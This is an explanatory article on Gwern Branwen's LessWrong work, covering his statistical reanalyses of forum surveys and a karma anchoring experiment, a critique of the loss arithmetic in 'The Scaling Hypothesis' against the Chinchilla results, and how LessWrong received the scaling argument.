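# Gwern Branwen on LessWrong: Statistics, Surveys and the Scaling Hypothesis

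## Who is Gwern Branwen, and what did the early surveys and statistics on LessWrong show?

Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a freelance writer and researcher who publishes long essays at gwern.net and has written on LessWrong since its early years. LessWrong is a public forum, founded in 2009, for writing about reasoning and, increasingly, the risks of AI. It grew out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog whose main authors were the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma.

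Gwern's home page lists AI, psychology and statistics as the site's subjects, and lists AI scaling first among the things Gwern is known for. That work took off with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its compute is the amount of calculation that training takes. In "The Scaling Hypothesis", Gwern argued that more of both could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are called timelines.

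In June 2026 Gwern ranked second of 185,779 accounts on LessWrong's list of top users, with 81,987 karma to Yudkowsky's 163,110. Such a total reflects years of steady commenting as much as the quality of any one argument. An older account, named gwern branwen, has comments from before the forum opened, including one about voting for the name LessWrong.com. Gwern's posts are often just a summary and a link. *LW anchoring experiment* (2013) has one paragraph and refers readers to gwern.net for the rest. The top comment, which scored one point more than the post, was a request for a very brief statement of the conclusions.

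Scott Alexander, who posted as Yvain, ran the early LessWrong surveys of members' backgrounds and beliefs. Gwern hosted copies of the data and reanalysed them. Respondents were mostly readers rather than contributors. Alexander's *2014 Survey Results* reported 1,503 respondents, 35% of whom had never registered an account, and a median karma of zero.

### Karma and the first comment

Gwern's statistical studies of the forum tended to start from someone else's offhand claim. In a chat on 27 February 2012, a member called Grognor remarked that the top-scoring articles very often had a first comment beginning with "upvoted", and suspected that the comment attracted votes. Another member, Boxo, objected that a good article would produce both the comment and the votes. Gwern assigned the comments at random to separate the two explanations.

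According to Gwern's full write-up, also called *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern registered a second account, Rhwawn, and used it to make some genuine comments and votes as cover. After publishing a post, Gwern flipped a coin and had Rhwawn comment "Upvoted" on heads or "Downvoted" on tails, with a stock reason such as "just enough math" or "not enough math". Rhwawn did not vote on the post. Thirty days later, Gwern recorded the post's karma. Gwern also invited eight other frequent authors to do the same with the shared account. Gwern planned to continue for a year but had lost interest by September 2012, with only 17 posts in the experiment.

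The eight "Upvoted" posts averaged 44.0 karma and the nine "Downvoted" posts 20.8. Nearly half of that gap comes from one very popular post by Alexander, which had 120 karma. Without it, the "Upvoted" average falls to 33.1.

Gwern then used a rank test, which considers only the order of the scores and not how far apart they are. Among the 72 possible pairs of an "Upvoted" and a "Downvoted" post, the "Upvoted" post scored higher in 53, counting ties as half. If the comments had no effect, an ordering at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). Leaving out Alexander's post raises that to 20%. The difference was in the direction Grognor expected, but it could be due to chance.

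A different model, a Poisson regression, gave a p-value below 0.0000000000000002. Poisson regression suits counts of independent events that arrive at a steady rate, and it assumes that the variance equals the mean. Posts with an average of 44 karma should then have a standard deviation of between 6 and 7, but the "Upvoted" group's was about 36. Karma varies far more than the model allows because posts differ in topic, author and readership, and the model treats all that variation as information about the coin flip. The residuals in Gwern's own output showed the poor fit, running from −6 to 9 when they should mostly lie between −2 and 2. The usual correction is to widen the standard errors to match the real spread. With Gwern's 17 numbers, they grow about fourfold and the p-value rises to roughly 0.06, or 0.13 without Alexander's post, which is close to the rank test's result.

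Gwern still counted the result as some evidence for an effect, on the grounds that a sample this small could reach p < 0.05 only if the comments had a "grotesquely large effect", and anchoring is usually subtle. This is fair as far as it goes, but it also means that the observed doubling is probably a big overestimate. A much larger randomized experiment on a social news site, which Gwern's write-up quotes, found that positive manipulation raised final ratings by 25% on average. An effect of that size on LessWrong would be about five karma points, and it would take hundreds of posts to detect reliably. TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a later post about the site's design, reads the experiment sensibly, as evidence against very strong bandwagon effects which leaves room for moderate ones. (It does get one detail wrong, since it has Rhwawn voting on the posts.)

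The clearest finding was one Gwern had not been looking for. The "Downvoted" comments averaged about −6 karma and the "Upvoted" ones close to zero, although the reasons they gave were equally empty. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to poor criticism and tolerant of "fluffy praise". The low scores also weaken the main comparison, because the site hid comments that scored low enough, so some readers may never have seen the "Downvoted" comments.

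Gwern defended the deception in the write-up's question-and-answer section, replying that the authors had volunteered, that a coin flip gave them an expected karma change of zero, and that people are already nudged by countless stimuli. But the readers whose votes Gwern was measuring had not volunteered. The expected change is also zero only if praise and criticism move votes by equal amounts, and the larger experiment found that they did not. Under the forum post, Carl Shulman asked whether Gwern hadn't criticized other people for this kind of thing. Gwern answered that any such cases must have differed in some relevant way, such as multiple fake accounts, extra votes, no analysis or clear damage. That answer distinguishes the experiment from vote-rigging but doesn't explain why readers' consent was unnecessary.

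### Donations by effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to give substantially and to direct the money where it will do the most good. A critic called su3su2u1 wrote that the median effective altruist in the LessWrong survey had donated nothing, which, if true, would suggest considerable hypocrisy. Alexander replied that many of these effective altruists were young and poor. He was giving about $5,000 a year by then, but five years earlier he would have been an enthusiast who reported donating $0.

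Gwern's *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014* checked this against two years of survey answers, 2,253 in all after excluding 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey. Self-identified effective altruists reported a median donation of $100, compared with $42.50 for everyone else, and a rank test found that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. These data contradict the claim that the median was zero, though $100 is a small amount for a movement built around giving. Respondents were indeed young, with a median age of 25, and 40% were students.

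Income and age could still account for the gap, or hide part of it. Gwern therefore fitted a regression to estimate how donations differ between effective altruists and others of the same age and income. Because a few people gave enormous sums, the model used the logarithm of the donation plus one dollar. In the simplest version, identifying as an effective altruist was associated with an increase of 1.27 on that scale, or a factor of about 3.5. The standard error implies a range of roughly 1.7 to 7.4. Each additional year of age was associated with donations about 10% larger, consistent with Alexander's explanation.

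The factor of 3.5 could reflect more people giving rather than larger typical gifts. At least a quarter of those who answered the donation question gave nothing, and on a log scale the step from $0 to $100 counts as much as the step from $100 to about $10,000.

Another problem is that the simple regression dropped 1,906 of the 2,253 responses, so the headline multiplier rests on 347 people. The regression included a second question about effective altruism that only the 2014 survey had asked, which excluded all 1,547 people from 2013, and blanks elsewhere excluded another 359. Gwern had also fitted a larger model that treats the two questions as signs of one underlying trait and uses incomplete responses. It too found a clear positive association (p = 0.004), so the direction doesn't depend on those 347 people. But this model assumes that people who skipped questions resemble those who answered,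 once its other variables are taken into account, and 44% had left income blank.

Gwern doubted whether the movement changes how much people give later in life, since the scatterplot had hardly any older effective altruists in it. The movement might get a 20-year-old to give $60 instead of $20, but the same person might have given $50,000 at the age of 50 anyway. In that case, Gwern wrote, the movement "has not done much good in the end". Two surveys taken a year apart can't settle this. They also can't show whether effective altruism causes people to give more, since some people may call themselves effective altruists because they already give.

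### Cryonics and the experienced member

Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Alexander noticed that newcomers in the survey gave a frozen person an average 21% chance of being revived, while experienced members gave 15%. Yet none of the newcomers had signed up for cryonics, compared with 13% of experienced members. Alexander's explanation was that time on LessWrong makes people more willing to act on a bet with poor odds and a large payoff.

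Mitchell Porter, another member, objected that averages can conceal separate groups. Among experienced members, those who had signed up for cryonics gave it an average chance of 26%, and those who hadn't gave it 12%. There may be hardly any sceptical members who sign up anyway, like the one at the centre of Alexander's story. Some optimists might simply sign up, while a larger number of pessimists pull down the average.

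Porter's point is good, but it doesn't rule out Alexander's idea. The 26% comes from only 18 people. More importantly, the right comparison is between newcomers and veterans who give the same odds. If veterans who give 25% odds sign up more often than newcomers who do, experience still affects sign-ups, or at least correlates with something that does.

Gwern set out to make that comparison in *LessWrong and cryonics*, pooling 3,920 responses from the 2009 and 2011–2014 surveys and proposing two models. In one, karma affects signing up only by changing a person's estimate of the odds. The other adds a direct path from karma to signing up, which Alexander's explanation requires.

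About 64% of the responses had all three answers. In those, the estimate correlated with willingness to sign up at 0.27, karma correlated with willingness at 0.06, and karma correlated with the estimate at −0.04. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.) The signs fit Alexander's story, but the correlations are small. Gwern attributed this partly to the skew in karma, which had a median of 0 and a maximum of 15,000. These three correlations allow a crude version of the test. With the estimate held fixed, karma and willingness correlate at about 0.07, which explains about half a percent of the variation, so if there is a direct path between them, this measure barely detects it.

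Even that figure is unreliable. Gwern meant to exclude anyone who had taken an earlier survey, but the pool contains 1,226 responses from 2014. Alexander's results for that year show 757 repeat respondents out of 1,503, so no more than 746 should have remained, and hundreds of people are probably in the data twice. Veterans may also be more doubtful because they are older, and they may sign up more because they have the money. The Brain Preservation Foundation, in *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey*, found that respondents over 26 in 2014 had a median estimate of 7%, compared with 10% for everyone.

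Gwern had put age on a to-do list, but the published analysis doesn't cover it. After a graph in which estimates bunch together as karma rises, the explanation of the two models breaks off just as it begins, and the rest is code with no results. Anyone who cites the page as a finding about LessWrong is citing Alexander's averages, Porter's objection and three weak correlations.

### Significance tests and fishing

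The anchoring and donation studies both rely on p-values, even though Gwern also criticized them on the forum. Gwern's *Against NHST*, on the site by late December 2012, collects the standard complaints about null-hypothesis significance testing. In that procedure, a researcher assumes there is no effect, calculates how probable data at least as extreme as the observed data would be on that assumption, and declares a discovery if the probability is below a threshold, usually 0.05.

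A p-value is the probability of the data if there is no effect. The most common mistake is to read a p-value of 0.05 as a 95% chance that the effect is real. Calculating that chance also requires knowing how plausible the effect was beforehand. *Against NHST* also complains that the 0.05 threshold is a custom with no cost-benefit reasoning behind it, and that the ritual draws attention away from how big an effect is and whether the study could have detected it. Gwern had first planned the anchoring experiment in this style, intending to announce a bias "triumphantly" if p was below 0.10 or 0.05 "or so".

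The post's list of abuses also includes data dredging and failing to correct for multiple tests. If researchers test 20 true null hypotheses at the 0.05 level, on average one will appear statistically significant, so correcting for multiple tests means requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. In an April 2013 thread, another member accused Gwern of not making this correction when looking for patterns in the 2012 survey.

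Gwern agreed that there had been no correction, and defended leaving it out. He argued that exploration is for finding ideas worth testing, and that a strict correction would throw out nearly all of them, including true ones. There was also no fixed list of tests to correct for, since people kept suggesting new ones in the comments. He added that the threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A false positive in medicine can kill people, but in an online survey done mostly for fun it is no worse than a false negative. The critic wasn't persuaded, and replied that people have historically been wrong a lot by reasoning this way.

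Gwern's argument about method is the stronger one, provided that everyone treats the results as leads. Correcting for multiple tests would also have changed the larger survey tables less than the critic supposed. Alexander's 2014 results include a long list of correlations headed "Fishing Expeditions", many of them based on around 1,300 answers. With that many answers, a correlation of 0.12 would remain significant after correction for a thousand tests. It is harder to say what such a correlation means. Gwern's later anthology *Everything Is Correlated* gathers papers which argue that almost any two real-world variables are at least slightly related, so a big enough sample will show a "significant" link between nearly any two of them.

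New data would have helped identify flukes. Gwern told the critic that the proper next step was to pick out the positive results from 2012, announce the exact analysis in advance, and run it on the 2013 survey. Gwern hadn't arranged to do this, and said it was because of not caring enough about the results.

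## What does "The Scaling Hypothesis" argue, and does the argument hold?

Gwern published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, and has added to it since. The essay first reviews GPT-3, then develops a theory of where intelligence comes from.

### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 has nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. Its output showed more knowledge and better writing, but Gwern was most struck by its ability to pick up a task from the prompt. A user types a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Gwern calls this meta-learning, or learning to learn. OpenAI hadn't built this ability in and had trained the model only to predict the next piece of text.

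*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) compared GPT-3 with seven smaller models. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76% without examples and 86% when the prompt contained fill-in-the-blank examples. The same format lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, examples doubled GPT-3's score to 30%, but a much smaller model trained for the task scored 37%.

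Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training text. Gwern writes as if it learns the task. If it mostly recognises tasks, it could fail on those unlike anything in the training text.

Gwern had expected the gains from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. Since they hadn't, larger models looked worth building, and they were affordable. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, a lot for a machine learning project but very little for a government. The world therefore had a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that could be used to train larger models as soon as someone decided to pay for it.

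### The strong and weak hypotheses

The strong scaling hypothesis is that researchers need only find one architecture that scales well and then train ever larger versions of it on varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

Gwern attributes a weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On this view, AGI requires researchers to find the right algorithms one by one until they have in effect copied each module of a mammal's brain. Each module will need a great deal of compute, but people must still invent and tune it. Gwern chose the label and inferred DeepMind's view from its research habits and its leaders' remarks.

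The disagreement is over how much people still have to invent. GPT-3 is evidence for the strong version, because meta-learning is the sort of ability that seemed to need its own module. But Gwern describes GPT as "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI. Gwern sketches a future system that combines a large pretrained network with a planning agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. Somebody has to design that combination, so Gwern defends a weaker claim than "just make it bigger".

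### Why predicting text might require reasoning

Pretraining is the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Gwern expresses loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. He describes a series of stages that a model passes through as its loss falls during training.

A model that guesses randomly among all possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits per byte. Learning how often each letter and spaces occur lowers the loss to about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, the output sounds human for a few sentences but then contradicts itself, for example by describing a living character as dead. Gwern estimates that people achieve about 0.7 bits. The figures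 are illustrative, and Gwern based them on watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

Each stage of learning is harder than the one before and improves prediction less. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned about gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Any reader would notice the mistake, but it hardly changes the average. Learning that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, or how to keep track of a dozen scheming dinner guests, lowers the average even less. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, though, it can improve only by getting such things right, which is why Gwern thinks that eliminating the last fractions of a bit requires most of what people mean by intelligence.

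Gwern then asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that reached a loss of 0.7 and predicted every string as well as a person does. These are different conditions because loss is an average. A model can match a person's average by being much better at names, dates and stock phrases while being worse at reasoning. Matching a person on every string would be hard without understanding, but no average loss guarantees such a match. The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor, which must get everything predictable right, and weaker for a model whose average loss merely equals a person's.

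### Memorising and general rules

Gwern combines several lines of research to suggest why a large network would learn a rule when it could memorise the answers. On this account, the network contains a vast number of sub-models, each a possible way of predicting some of the text. Many of them fit chance patterns in the data, but their errors tend to average out, which leaves a bias towards simple solutions.

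For example, there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space that a general method would take up. With few examples, memorising takes less space, and training finds it first. As Gwern puts it, "Neural nets are lazy". As the number of examples grows, the memorised sums take up more space while the general method stays the same size. At some point the general method becomes the more compact way to predict the text, and the network may switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern explains meta-learning in the same way. When a model is trained on enough slightly different tasks, a general method for working out the task takes less space than a separate method for each.

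Some evidence from outside language fits this. In game-playing experiments that Gwern cites, agents trained on hundreds of levels learned them individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. Gwern collects many such cases under the name "blessings of scale". These cases make the mechanism plausible, but Gwern cannot calculate when a switch will come and has no evidence from inside GPT-3 that its arithmetic works this way.

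### Gwern's own doubts

Gwern was "highly skeptical" of the scaling hypothesis in the 2000s, when it seemed like numerology and there were no general algorithms to scale, but admits in the essay to having been wrong. Gwern had never found the pretraining argument convincing either, though it was "logically impeccable". It felt like a magic trick and resembled other schemes that solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe.

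The essay lists several ways the scaling hypothesis could have failed. Text might contain such faint traces of reasoning that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The networks might have to be 100 orders of magnitude larger, or they might lack something essential and level off at poor performance. They might also keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper. Gwern answers all of these with GPT-3, which improved in interesting ways for a few million dollars.

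That reply rules out the most pessimistic possibilities, but it doesn't establish where the gains end. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a later LessWrong post, raises the possibility that most of the abilities people mean by AGI lie in the final, tiny reduction in loss, which is too small to measure, let alone achieve. The pretraining argument doesn't exclude this. The case for expecting more from the next model is that the last one brought gains, which is decent evidence about the next step but much weaker evidence about the tenth.

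### Working the loss formula

Gwern tried to estimate how much further the loss would fall, using a scaling law that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their models:

Loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.675, or 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the loss would be 2.57 × 0.484, or 1.24.

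Gwern began with a perplexity of about 10 for GPT-2, meaning that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Gwern took the base-2 logarithm, got 3.32, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss.

But a base-2 logarithm gives bits, and the formula appears to give nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Brown and colleagues don't state a unit in their text, but they describe their curve as a continuation of the one found by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who measure loss in nats. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also gives 1.76 at GPT-3's compute, very close to 1.73. Their formula for model size gives 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, at the size of GPT-2.

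So the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. This is approximate, because the two models' figures seem to come from different collections of text. The correction helps Gwern's argument. Gwern asks what another cut of about 30% would bring, given how much a 50% cut had brought. In the right units, a 25% cut had brought all of those gains, and the formula predicted a further 28% cut.

The comparison with humans comes out worse. In a footnote, Gwern guesses from a few patchy benchmarks that GPT-3 has about twice a human's loss. That would put humans at 0.86 on the formula's scale, and reaching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. Gwern admits that the extrapolation is irresponsible. It also contradicts the ladder. Kaplan and colleagues report an average of 4.3 characters per token in their text, which allows a rough conversion:

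| | Nats per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| Human, according to the ladder | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 0.42 |
| Human, according to the footnote | 0.86 | 0.29 |

GPT-3 already predicted text better than people by the ladder's standard of 0.7 bits per character. The footnote sets a much higher human standard. Gwern quotes Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that the entropy of English is 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and the footnote has people predicting text more than twice as well as the best end of that range. Shannon's subjects were guessing at different text, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, GPT-3 clearly didn't reason as well as a person. Either 0.7 is the wrong human figure for web text, or matching people's average prediction accuracy isn't enough to reason as well as they do.

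### The Chinchilla correction

The formula also assumes that developers divide their compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of it for a larger model. With ten times the compute, they would make the model five times larger and only double the data. OpenAI followed their analysis and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

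Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. With 70 billion parameters, it beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to runs they had not trained to completion, which made large models trained briefly look better than they were.

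Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a new formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

Loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model couldn't predict which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. With GPT-3's numbers they come to about 0.06 and 0.25, for a total of 2.00. Making GPT-3 infinitely large but training it on the same text would thus have lowered its loss by only about 0.06, so most of the possible improvement had to come from more data.

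With 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, divided optimally, this formula predicts a loss of about 1.78, a fall of 11% compared with 28% in Gwern's extrapolation. The two formulas were fitted to different text, split into different tokens, so a floor of 1.69 in one doesn't prove that 1.24 is impossible in the other. But the older formula has no floor, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero, which can't be right for any real text.

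Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own laws would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten in compute. GPT-3 was already close to that point, and Gwern's hypothetical successor, at 3.64 million, was far beyond it. Gwern made the forecast conditional on the curve continuing that far, but this was a much bigger assumption than the essay makes it seem, and the figure of 2.2 million for reaching human level has no good basis.

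The floor weakens the broader argument less. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor would measure progress better than the loss itself, and that even a small reduction in it might mean a large gain in ability. By the Chinchilla formula, 1,000 times more compute removes about 70% of GPT-3's distance from the floor. Someone who believes the last bits matter most could reasonably find that more exciting than a 28% fall in total loss.

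### From loss to abilities

Gwern asks what future models would learn from a lower loss, and answers "I don't know", adding that apparently nobody else does either. This is the biggest gap between the graphs and the conclusion. A scaling law forecasts the average loss over all the text, but not which parts of the text the model will predict better. On Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of text, GPT-3's loss was 16% lower than GPT-2's. On LAMBADA, where the last word often depends on the whole passage, it was 49% lower. Some LAMBADA passages had got into GPT-3's training data, although Brown and colleagues judged the effect negligible. The contrast fits Gwern's idea that later gains come from harder material, but no one could have predicted it from the overall curve.

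More recent evidence is mixed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), defends something close to Gwern's thesis, arguing that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published losses, measured on its own code, fell by only about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. OpenAI's models improved enormously over those years, as one would expect from Gwern's claim about the last bits.

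Much of that improvement came from something other than lower pretraining loss, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 even had a lower loss than o3 but a worse score, 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's analysis of the figures. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

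This counts against the strong hypothesis in its purest form, where a larger predictor is all that anyone needs, but it doesn't refute the pretraining argument, which concerns what a network learns from text. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he still regards loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. The position of the floor is also still unknown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists this among the drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development.

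### The appendix on agency

In a later appendix, Gwern argues that large predictive models tend to become agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. Human writing is full of people planning things, so a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate planners. Such a model will act if it is connected to a robot, as in Gwern's example of SayCan, where a language model directs a robot to find a can of Coke and bring it back.

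Gwern argues that removing human data wouldn't reliably prevent this, because thinking in terms of goals is a useful shortcut even for lifeless things. It is easier to predict a river's course by treating the river as if it were trying to get downhill than by simulating every current. A model of Pluto's orbit alone wouldn't need this shortcut, but a model trained on thousands of different physical systems might learn it as a general method and could then apply it elsewhere.

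The appendix quotes Janus, a writer on language models, who finds it unnatural to regard GPT as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus compares this to regarding physics as an agent that cares only about evolving the universe according to its laws, and argues that positing such an agent is at best unnecessary and can suggest dubious predictions. Gwern accepts the comparison but replies that descriptions in terms of goals are simpler and more useful for physics too, however strange they feel.

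Janus has the stronger argument here. A system doesn't necessarily have a goal just because an observer finds it useful to describe it that way, and a model that uses goals to predict rivers needn't have any goals of its own. But Gwern's argument from imitation doesn't depend on the physics. If a model can produce a competent plan in the voice of a character, and someone has given it the means to carry out the plan, the danger is much the same whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character.

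## Did Gwern's essays change LessWrong's views of GPT-3 and AI timelines?

Gwern's writing gave LessWrong its best-known statement of the case that scaling could lead to AGI. It is much harder to show that his writing changed when members expected AGI to arrive. The evidence consists of citations and personal accounts, and in most of those accounts people credit GPT-3 itself.

### How the argument reached the forum

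OpenAI put the GPT-3 paper online on 28 May 2020, and Gwern's commentary first appeared in that month's newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), alongside links on topics such as genetics and slime moulds. The newsletter had just reached its mailing service's limit of 5,000 subscribers, so the commentary had an audience outside LessWrong from the start. Gwern later turned the commentary into the standalone essay.

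Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", and sums up the consensus as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". That was the title of a post by nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous writer who ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2 and considered GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist argued that the paper oversold GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. On many individual tests, the gains had mostly flattened out by 175 billion parameters, still short of what models trained for the task could do. Nostalgebraist named Gwern among the people impressed by the supposed novelty.

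Both views were circulating on LessWrong within weeks, so neither was a consensus there. In June 2020, Scott Alexander contrasted Gwern's and nostalgebraist's views in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* on his blog, Slate Star Codex.

Gwern's own announcements about scaling drew little response. According to LessWrong's *Scaling Laws*, an index of posts on the subject, the October 2020 post announcing r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for scaling research, got 21 points and no comments. A bibliography of scaling papers in October 2021 got 35 points and nine comments, several of them about a missing link. nostalgebraist's 2022 post on the Chinchilla results got 425 points and 129 comments, though the comparison is a little unfair because a full essay gives people more to vote on than a link does. Gwern's argument spread mainly through comments under other people's posts and quotations from the essay.

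By January 2022, the scaling hypothesis had spread on LessWrong and was associated with Gwern. In *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical member called delton137 described Gwern as perhaps the best-known promoter of the idea that scaling is something to worry about. The post also cites an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* titled "The scaling hypothesis: a plan for building AGI". It quotes a July 2021 remark by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who later worked on safety at Anthropic, that "prosaic alignment" might be the only kind people would get. The term means making AI safe when it is built with roughly present methods. These examples don't show how many members believed the hypothesis, or whether they believed it because of Gwern.

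### Would anyone else have scaled?

In July 2020 the machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang* that GPT-3 would within months prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger. He put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily afford a billion-dollar language model. Cheaper hardware might also cut the cost of a petaflop/s-day from $1,000 to as little as $25.

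Jones's post doesn't credit Gwern. It starts from a remark by another member, orthonormal, in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* that work like OpenAI's at least reduces the chance of a hardware overhang. Jones worried that the overhang already existed.

In the comments on *Are we in an AI overhang*, a reader asked why Google, which had invented the architecture behind GPT-3, hadn't already trained a similar model privately. Gwern answered that Google Brain was too focused on short-term products, that DeepMind expected to build AGI one brain-like module at a time, and that neither believed in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. His answer weakens the case for Jones's forecast, because companies that don't believe in scaling won't rush to spend a billion dollars on it. Gwern later used almost the same words in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, and in its summary he called an arms race unlikely.

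In the notice promoting Jones's post, one of the forum's editors said that Gwern's comment in particular had helped them form a partial map of the field. Another reader said that this and an earlier comment by Gwern had prompted them to think about theories of AI alongside abandoned theories in physics. A third wondered whether the comment should get so much attention, since it amounted to a persuasive essay on why other laboratories should compete with OpenAI. These are the most direct statements of Gwern's influence from 2020, and they concern how AI companies think, without giving a date for AGI.

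In August the same claim became the main premise in a thread about whether OpenAI was increasing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. If nobody else with enough money wanted to build much larger models, those models might not have appeared for years without OpenAI, so OpenAI was using up time that safety researchers needed. One member challenged anyone who disagreed to show where Gwern was wrong.

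Another member responded to the challenge by arguing that models had been growing anyway, because larger ones worked better. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter model mainly to test some software. A company could decide to spend $5 million on a better product without having a theory of intelligence. On this view, OpenAI's conviction had put it at most a few years ahead.

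Gwern agreed that scaling would have happened eventually, but replied that a few years could decide who reached AGI first and were a large part of the time remaining, now that many people's timelines had "shrunk rapidly". Gwern's rule of thumb was that a laboratory will bet on scale only if its resources multiplied by its fanaticism pass some threshold, though the other member pointed out that Gwern had written the inequality the wrong way round. Researchers could have trained large image-recognition networks years before AlexNet, the 2012 system that made them popular. According to Gwern, they waited until the hardware cost about $1,000 because nobody was fanatical enough to pay more.

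The best reply was that it's hard to be fanatical without results, and that by 2020 there were plenty of results. Gwern's history concerns people who had not seen GPT-3, so it explains why OpenAI built it first much better than it predicts what rivals would do next. Gwern also noted that 86 days after the paper no one had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's, but a company that decided to build one on the day of the paper might well have needed longer.

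The question was also somewhat unclear. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, pointed out that the answer depends on the alternative being considered. If OpenAI had collapsed, some of its researchers would presumably have kept working on large models elsewhere. Gwern's claim was about institutions, so it couldn't settle what individual researchers would have done.

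### The case against the enthusiasts

In November 2021 nostalgebraist published *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft from that July. It attributes the argument it attacks to Gwern, among others, and quotes *The Scaling Hypothesis* at length.

nostalgebraist accepted the pretraining argument and expected the loss to keep falling. The draft disputes only the claim that each affordable increase in size makes models noticeably smarter, which rests almost entirely on GPT-3 being smarter than GPT-2. Most of the draft is about whether it was.

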